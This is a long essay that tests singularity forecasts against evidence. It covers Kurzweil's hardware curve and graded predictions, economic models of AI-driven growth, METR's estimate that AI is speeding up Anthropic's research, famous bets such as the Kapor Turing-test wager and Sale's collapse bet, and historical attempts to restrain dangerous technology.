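Kurzweil can fit these figures into his law, which holds that success attracts resources. But they show that progress depended much more on added resources than his equations suggest, since the equations have no term for rising difficulty. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so growth that depends on adding them has to slow unless something replaces human researchers.

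AI might replace them, and a small change to Kurzweil's model shows what would follow. Let W be the power of chips and R the research effort, and let b measure how fast the problems get harder:

dW/dt = k·R·W^(1−b)

If W grows steadily at 35 percent a year while R rises by about 7 percent a year, b is about 0.2. If machines then take over the research, so that R rises in step with W, W increases at a rate proportional to W^(2−b). This growth is hyperbolic if b is below 1. If b is above 1, percentage growth keeps slowing even though machines do all the research.

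In this model, the chip figures support Kurzweil, because difficulty rises slowly compared with the gains. But Bloom and his colleagues put b at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which would prevent an explosion. The model also favors Kurzweil by assuming that twice the computing power yields twice the research, although chip designers need factories and experiments as well as thought.

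Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has argued that designing minds is a difficult problem. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he supposes that the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence of the mind being designed. On that assumption, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

That figure doesn't fit Naam's own example. By his rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 had already solved a problem with a difficulty of 4 when it built a mind with an intelligence of 2. A designer twice as able should be able to solve a problem with a difficulty of 8, and so build a mind of about 2.8. The sequence runs 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, and never passes 4. Naam is still right that self-improvement can level off, but in his example that takes several generations. The calculation also gives every generation the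 same time and equipment, whereas a company could build more computers and run thousands of copies of each mind.

### Fast computers in a slower economy

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2011), the neuroscientist David Linden accepts that biologists collect data at an exponentially growing rate but says that their understanding grows only linearly. In genetics, for example, the cost of reading a human genome fell more than a hundred-thousandfold between 2001 and 2022, but doctors' understanding of disease did not improve nearly as much.

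Stored data sometimes does lead to insight fairly suddenly. Biologists spent decades working out the shapes of fewer than 200,000 proteins. AlphaFold, an AI program trained on these results, had predicted about 200 million more by 2022. Linden can answer that a protein's shape is only a small part of understanding a cell, and that researchers must still test which predictions matter to patients.

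The Australian economist John Quiggin sees a similar gap between computing and everything else. He first posted his review of Kurzweil's book in *Singularity draft review* (2005), saw little need to change it in *Singularity review repost* (2012), and published it again as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He begins by noting that the book took six weeks to reach him by post from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to arrive by steamship, while anyone with an Internet connection could download shelves of books within minutes.

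Quiggin thinks that people who spend their lives at computers mistake progress in computing for progress in general. He says that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly, and that nothing from recent biotechnology had done as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill. By his account, Kurzweil and his followers reply that slow cars won't matter once people can send their minds at the speed of light, but this assumes that the forecast is correct.

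The essayist deBoer argues in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* that most of the great improvements came between about 1870 and 1970. He cites American infant mortality, which fell from about 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 today. Deaths can't fall below zero, however, so percentage declines are a fairer measure. Infant mortality halved about every 30 years from 1900 to 1970 and about every 18 years from then until the mid-1990s, but it has since fallen by only about a quarter. The fastest progress therefore came later than deBoer says, but progress has slowed in the decades when computers improved most.

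Whether fast growth in computing spreads depends on how people spend the money it saves. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, reissued again in November 2026, Quiggin explains this using the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price of computing doubles purchases, so total spending stays the same. Small differences in elasticity change the result greatly. If the price falls a thousandfold, spending quadruples at an elasticity of 1.2 and drops to a quarter at 0.8.

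Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. He thinks superintelligent agents would push it much higher and let AI take over the economy. Otherwise, AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unchanged, and most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. He currently finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says nobody can be sure.

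William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, had turned the same idea into tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). If computing takes 10 percent of spending and grows by 50 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent, the whole economy grows by about 6 percent. If people shift their spending towards computing until it takes 40 percent, growth rises to about 21 percent. If computing's share falls to 5 percent, growth drops to about 3.5 percent, even though computing still grows by 50 percent a year. On the production side, Nordhaus reasoned that if machines could readily replace workers, capital should take an ever larger share of income, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

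Most of his tests came out against an approaching singularity. A few, such as the one for capital's share of income, showed movement toward a singularity, but so slow that the economy would need roughly the rest of the century or longer to reach the threshold. His data are from before the recent boom in AI, so they can't show what will happen next. The tests are still useful because they would detect a transformation confined to a few industries.

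The economist Noah Smith suggests that such a transformation might not be one smooth acceleration. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he observes that a technology usually becomes worth adopting at some threshold, very quickly raises productivity in the work it is used for, and then has little more to add. He calls the result many "little local Singularities". Each would follow its own S-curve, and the growth of the whole economy would depend on how many came at once.

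### The 2001 curve and present hardware

Kurzweil's curve can be checked directly because it gives a number for every year. For 2026 it gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000, with a doubling time of ten to eleven months.

Modern chips fall far short of this, and how far depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. It is about four times slower on 16-bit numbers and more than a hundred times slower on ordinary 32-bit ones. Nvidia's chief executive said such chips would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. The table assumes $35,000 and excludes the cost of the rest of the computer.

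| | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Year when Kurzweil's curve reaches this level |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve for 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| B200, 4-bit numbers | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2018 |
| B200, 16-bit numbers | 6 × 10¹³ | 2016 |
| B200, 32-bit numbers | 2 × 10¹² | 2011 |

The 4-bit figure is the fairest to Kurzweil, who counted only the simple calculations that neural networks need, but it is about 400 times too low. If a newer chip were five times better for its price, its figure would still be about 80 times too low.

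Figures in Kurzweil's own later book also fall short of the 2001 curve. In a review for The Spectator, Honigmann reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion when the book came out in 2024, a gain of 4,000 times, or a doubling every 19 months. On the 2001 curve, the gain over the same period would have been more than 400,000 times. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar was rising by about 30 percent a year when the precision of the numbers stayed fixed. That is slower still, a doubling about every 32 months. Part of the apparent progress in AI chips therefore comes from calculating with less precise numbers, and designers who have already gone from 32 bits to 4 can't reduce precision much further.

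Hardware has therefore kept improving, but progress has not sped up in the way the double exponential requires. If the doubling time stays at 19 months, $1,000 will buy what he estimates to be one brain's capacity around 2038, not 2023, and that of all human brains around 2090, not 2049.

This is a serious failure of the curve, but it weakens the forecast of intelligent machines less. Companies spent billions on large computers instead of waiting for a thousand-dollar one, and they found better ways to train programs on them. The 2045 date is harder to defend, unless something other than cheaper chips speeds up progress.

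### AI that speeds up AI research

That something might be AI itself, as Good expected. Several recent measurements bear on it, though they measure rather different things.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

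The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In September 2026, Epoch put the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress in publicly released AI has therefore had one clear increase in pace, around April 2024, and has been steady since.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), outside researchers from METR held about fifteen interviews at the company between August and October and examined internal data, receiving no payment apart from free use of the models.

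METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI caused most of it, "perhaps ≈80%", in a passage that Noahpinion quotes.

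This is less of a contradiction of the system card than it may seem. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times. That is a large effect but still not a doubling. The estimates are also rising. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and a later card about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

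Employees who used the strongest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves little weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and said that such surveys had small samples and poor questions, and that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Even if the figure is accurate, the overall pace of work could have only doubled. This would happen if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

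The main estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the data, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. TheZvi concedes that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump with no change of trend afterwards, so the case for continuing acceleration depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

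Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but says the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment, and METR is unsure. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold,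 though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

People who accept these numbers still disagree about what they imply, and Noahpinion sets out both sides. Naam says that AI so far automates only short pieces of research, and that each further gain will need exponentially more computing and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, much as Bloom and his colleagues found for chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where programs improved very quickly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

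Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research that give a quick and clear result, such as making a program run faster. Testing an idea that matters only at full scale requires an expensive training run, and a researcher who thinks 50 times faster waits just as long for it to finish. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress, but according to TheZvi, Anthropic had its analysis of them redacted.

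### Telling a lasting acceleration from a steep stretch

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton CITP, points out that a singularity is a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. So whether that rate is still rising matters more than how high the curve has reached. On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning. It is 10 percent below its starting value when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 25 percent below at a quarter. Nobody has good enough data on AI to detect such a fall, and estimates of even the present pace differ by a factor of two or more. Individual tests are a poor guide because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they eventually level off into an S-curve whether or not AI progress slows.

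More time will make it easier to tell a single jump in pace from continuing acceleration. Suppose that Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace. If the change was a single jump, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, they will bring more than eight. After only one year, the figures would be two and nearly three, which would be hard to tell apart with present methods.

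A company's costs would give an earlier clue. If its progress kept accelerating while its staff, computing and spending stayed level, AI would have to be doing the extra work. If progress continued only because the company spent more each year, AI would be following the same path as chips, and progress would slow when money or electricity ran short. Letting outsiders publish a company's research spending alongside its progress would do more to settle the question than another record test score.

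The last sign to look for is whether AI's effects spread across the economy. If AI were transforming only coding and mathematics, Quiggin's second outcome, the rest of the economy would grow much as before. If it were transforming the whole economy, Nordhaus's measures should move together: productivity growth would rise for many years, capital would take a quickly growing share of income, and spending on computing would rise even as its price fell. A data-centre boom alone could produce that spending for a while, but it could not keep productivity growth rising across hospitals, farms and building sites.

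## How the predictions of both sides have fared

Optimists and critics have both made predictions whose dates have now passed. A fair comparison can include only predictions that name a date and that an outsider could check. This excludes claims that can't be proven wrong, such as Kaczynski's prediction of disaster "sooner or later" or Kurzweil's belief that useful technologies eventually prevail.

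### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than anyone else in this debate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 percent were entirely or essentially correct. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that other people often repeat this figure.

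Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if what it described was only a few years away at the end of 2009. He thinks this is fair because the book made its predictions by decade. But a delay of three years is large for a forecast made ten years ahead.

Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions probably matters more. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. He also defends his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, although he cites a forecast that one leading type would have only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

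Kurzweil sometimes defends a weaker claim than the one he made elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling an audience in 2005 that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothes and surroundings, and that images written directly onto the retina would provide "full-immersion virtual reality". In his 2010 review, he points out that he had predicted in his book only that such displays would exist, and that soldiers and a few Japanese customers had them. He is right about the book, but he promised much more in the talk.

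### What independent graders found

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them in random order and gave credit for anything that had come true by 2011. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

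| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |
| Number of gradings | 531 | 3,078 |

A separate group of volunteers on a site called Youtopia judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly, rating 30 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. However, they did not work through the statements in a randomised order.

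Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the book into predictions differently, but this explains only a small part of the gap between 86 and 42 percent. Even if all 25 of Armstrong's additional statements were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74 percent of 172. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether particular predictions came true. Some volunteers may not have known that a product existed, as a reader suggested under Armstrong's post, but this probably didn't happen often enough to account for the remaining 30 or so percentage points.

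Neither percentage is a good measure of foresight, because the predictions aren't independent. Someone who expects faster chips can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition, and will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can also raise the score of a forecaster who was mistaken. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the technology hadn't arrived.

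Some predictions were also much easier than others. The volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Their second choice was more impressive: people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, yet databases would record practically every move they made. Nobody asked a group of well-informed people in 1999 to forecast the same things, so there is no baseline. Armstrong considered 42 percent a good score for claims this specific, which seems right. He thought Kurzweil was much worse at judging his own record than at forecasting.

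Armstrong's readers proposed two simple explanations that fit the drop from 42 percent to 24 percent. Kurzweil might be right about what will happen but about ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In the same book, he forecast human-level artificial intelligence by 2029. It would arrive in 2039 if he was ten years early, or in 2059 if he expected progress to be twice as fast as it is.

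But Kurzweil's errors are too uneven for either rule to work well. The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five, which they judged false and which all concerned virtual reality or simulated touch. Another reader noticed that he had expected too much from hardware and biology but had done better on software, because machine translation, speech recognition and live captions became good just before 2020. This pattern makes his date for human-level AI more plausible than his date for merging with it, because the merger needs nanobots in the brain as well as software.

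### Hits, misses and pending cases

The table scores some of the main dated forecasts by Kurzweil and Vinge.

| Forecast | Due | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion (Kurzweil) | 1998 | Hit, in 1997 |
| People can't tell a virtual visitor from a real one (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Miss |
| $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a brain (Kurzweil) | 2023 | Miss, still about 80 times too little |
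| Life expectancy grows by more than a year each year (Kurzweil) | About 2011 | Miss |
| Nanobots work in the bloodstream (Kurzweil) | 2020s | Pending, but nobody has built one |
| Artificial intelligence reaches the human level (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Pending |
| Superhuman intelligence arrives (Vinge) | 2005–2030 | Pending |

The miss on computing counts more heavily against Kurzweil because he wrote in 2010 that his most important predictions might be the ones implicit in his graphs. In his 1999 book he had made an even bolder prediction, that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's prices would match the brain. Future and Cosmos' blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple machine that cost more than $10,000 and found the machine about a thousand times too slow. The comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that a more precise one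 would hardly change the conclusion.

Life expectancy in the United States rose by only about two years between 2001 and 2024. Kurzweil has revised his forecast and now expects it to start growing by a year each year around 2030.

Vinge's forecast has not been wrong so far, but it was not very risky, since its range covers 25 years. It ends at the close of 2030, a year later than Kurzweil's.

### The bet on the Turing test

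In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, the date Kurzweil had forecast. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to a copy of the page for *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002). Kapor thinks a machine that has no body and has not lived a human life will be recognizable as a machine.

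The wager's rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer has to persuade at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. All candidates may lie about their lives.

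Researchers have already reported a pass under easier conditions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes and then choose the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, an earlier model without those instructions, 21 percent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. UC San Diego reported in *AI can seem more human than real humans*, its article on the study, that performance dropped sharply without the persona. Success in such a test therefore depends a good deal on acting ability, which is rather different from intelligence.

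More time seems to help the judges. Temtsin (2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the program for a person. Participants took more than five minutes on average to decide, which may explain why machines have done better in shorter tests. But Temtsin used GPT-4, an older model, which may also explain the difference. Neither study comes close to a two-hour interview with a judge the organisers have chosen.

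The published rules also require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, an omission that could decide the bet. Leaving aside the ranking, a computer with an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of three judges in about 22 percent of trials. It would pass at least one of three trials about 52 percent of the time, but all three only about 1 percent of the time. A committee with one member for each side and a third chosen by those two will have to settle how many passes are required.

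Kurzweil's bet is open until the end of 2029. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the site Metaculus together gave him an 85 percent chance of winning, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The same page showed a median estimate of May 2029 for a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges. The forecasters apparently think either that the bet's rules are easier than that test's or that its committee will be lenient.

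### Kirkpatrick Sale and the collapse of 2020

Kirkpatrick Sale made the critics' best-known dated forecast. In 1995 Kevin Kelly interviewed him for *Wired* and asked whether he would bet on the collapse of industrial civilization. Elon University's archive of Internet predictions includes the exchange. Kelly bet $1,000 that in 2020 the world would not be "even close" to a convergence of three disasters. Sale accepted, and they chose William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both, to hold the money.

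The table compares what Sale said he expected with Patrick's decision of 31 December 2020. Kelly (2021) prints both in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*.

| Test | What Sale described | Patrick's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | The dollar, yen and mark become worthless, in a slump many times worse than that of the 1930s | Kelly wins easily |
| War between rich and poor | The poorest fifth rebel within societies, and poor nations rise up against rich ones | A toss-up, with an edge to Sale |
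| Environmental disaster | Australia becomes unlivable because of the ozone hole, and Africa south of the Sahara because of new diseases | Sale wins |

Patrick ruled that Kelly had won the bet because all three disasters had to happen together, but he called the result "a squeaker", mainly because of how Kelly had phrased the bet. Patrick asked whether the world was anywhere near a disaster, and he thought it was, given the record heat, fires and melting ice. Kelly conceded that the environmental prediction was half true and that "close" was a poor choice of word.

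Sale did much worse when judged against his own descriptions. In 2020, more than a billion people lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and Australia was still inhabited. There was a pandemic, which Kelly considered the best evidence for an environmental disaster, but it did not force people to abandon any continent.

Sale refused to accept the verdict. He had already argued in a book published that year that the collapses had begun, according to BookTrib's *The Collapse of 2020 by Kirkpatrick Sale* (2020). Rad Geek's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021) quotes his reply to *Wired* that the trajectory of disasters showed the world was much closer to his prediction. Kelly answered that it had been a gentleman's bet and called Sale a cad. Sale's defence resembles Kurzweil's "essentially correct", since both men count something as having happened because they think it is coming.

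Kelly offered to double the stake and bet that there would be no collapse by 2045 either, but Sale did not accept.

### A biological disaster that nobody could classify

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a narrower prediction, closer to Joy's fears. In 2017 he bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. According to UnHerd, the event had to happen within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. On his blog, the writer Bob Ostertag quotes Rees's definition of bioerror, which is an accident with the same effect as a terror attack.

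Pinker based his argument on the record of bioterrorism. In the only successful attacks he knew of, a religious cult made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax killed five. He added that very few people want to cause senseless destruction, and that their plans tend to go wrong. This is a good argument about terrorists but a weaker one about accidents. Pinker counted a Soviet anthrax leak that killed 66 people, but not the influenza of 1977, which may have killed several hundred thousand. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 strain came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to one from the 1950s.

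Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, which under the terms of the bet include people who needed hospital treatment. The outcome therefore depends on where the virus came from. Rees has won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker has won if it passed to people from animals outside a laboratory. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. The bet was still unsettled in June 2021, when Rees asked in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) whether it was time to name a winner. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

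A win for Rees would only partly support Joy. It would show that a laboratory accident can kill millions, which Joy also feared, but not that a few people can use published knowledge to make a plague on purpose.

### Joy's dangers in 2026

Joy gave a date for only some of his dangers. In 2000 he expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers within twenty years, and that forecast has failed. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or an artificial machine that copies itself in the wild. In 2021 American researchers reported the nearest thing so far, small clumps of frog cells that could push loose cells together into new clumps, which then did the same. The process stopped after a few generations and worked only in a dish supplied with loose cells.

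Joy's forecast about computers has held up better. He predicted machines a million times as fast as the personal computers of 2000, which did roughly a billion calculations a second. That would be 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Nvidia's B200 chip already exceeds that speed on 4-bit numbers, but reaches less than a tenth of it on ordinary 32-bit numbers. The intelligent robot that Joy thought might be possible by 2030 has not been built yet.

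He set no date for an engineered plague, so the fact that none has happened doesn't count against him. The necessary skill, though, has clearly spread among experts. In 2017 a small Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. In 2025 researchers in California used artificial intelligence to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of them worked.

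It is less clear that the skill has spread to amateurs, who worried Joy more. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the Internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

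This should reassure people about mid-2025 models more than about later ones. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and from the pooled results the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one. Almost everyone in both groups failed to finish, so practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025, as Joy's critics would have expected, though a trained biologist who turned to violence would not face the same obstacle.

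### Claims that the singularity has begun

Since 2025 several heads of AI companies have suggested that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted "We have entered the Singularity" in reply to a programmer who had finished more personal projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has spoken more cautiously of the "foothills" of the singularity.

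One reason to listen to these men is that they know about systems the public hasn't seen. But they also sell the technology, and they don't say what would prove any of their statements wrong. The statements can still be compared with the three senses of the word.

Altman's specific forecasts conflict with his phrase "event horizon", which suggests a singularity in Vinge's sense, where nobody can see what lies ahead. He expects systems that produce new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027, and he says that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. These forecasts may turn out to be wrong, but that wouldn't show that we had passed an event horizon, because many forecasts failed before anyone had built a thinking machine.

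Altman's "takeoff" suggests Good's intelligence explosion, and he has more of a case here. Researchers do use AI to build better AI, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the best evidence that this matters. Altman calls this use of AI only a "larval version" of self-improvement and says it differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also places full self-improvement in the future. In May 2026 he gave a roughly 60 percent probability that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His forecast is more useful than the others because it gives a date and describes a recognisable event.

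Musk's statement best fits Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. A programmer who does ten years' worth of hobby projects in two weeks has seen fast change, but most other people's work, health and homes have changed much less. Kurzweil still expects the singularity in 2045.

Hassabis's "foothills" claim may be the hardest to refute, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. The past always seems nearly flat and the future very steep, so a technologist in 1966 or 1999 could have used the same image just as reasonably. To make the claim testable, Hassabis would have to specify how steep the slope should be in, say, 2030.

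## Whether dangerous technology can be held back

Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Kaczynski make different predictions about what happens when people try to give up a dangerous technology, and there have now been enough attempts to test them. In 2000, Joy expected that countries and companies could give up whole lines of research if compliance could be verified. Kurzweil thinks broad bans will fail and favours narrow limits combined with defences. Kaczynski expects both approaches to fail, because those who hold back for the sake of the long term lose ground to rivals who don't.

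A technology may also stay unbuilt because it is too difficult or because nobody wants it. An attempt at restraint is therefore good evidence about whether restraint works only if somebody was able to build the technology and had a reason to.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg brought seven scientists together at MIT in April 1974 to discuss the hazards. In July they published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. The letter covered experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists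 protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, which the library calls the first in the history of science.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments under precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded. University committees checked proposals, and scientists could notice many violations by reading one another's papers. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and the NIH relaxed most of its rules within a few years.

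Asilomar fits Kurzweil's position best. The scientists paused particular experiments for about seven months while the rest of biology carried on, then replaced the ban with safeguards. It was also an easy test, because everyone stopped at once, so nobody fell far behind, and there was hardly any industry to object. Genentech, which first produced human insulin using recombinant DNA, opened only in 1976. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to show restraint but commercial rivals rarely do. The breach in San Francisco is consistent with this, since insulin was the field's most valuable prize.

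### A treaty without inspectors

The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. A month after the conference, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, banning countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

Bill Joy based his hopes largely on the decision that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In Wired, Joy called this a "shining example" of relinquishment, but the United States lost little military power, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield.

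The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian. Together with the army's own laboratories, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

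The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for Kaczynski's theory, since a great power broke its promise as soon as it had made it. But the theory also predicts that a country that cheats will gain on a rival that holds back, and there is no sign that the Soviet Union did. It spent heavily on secret weapons, which could not deter anyone who didn't know about them, and it later collapsed for other reasons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If many of his colleagues believed the same, inspections might have exposed the programme and also removed one reason for it.

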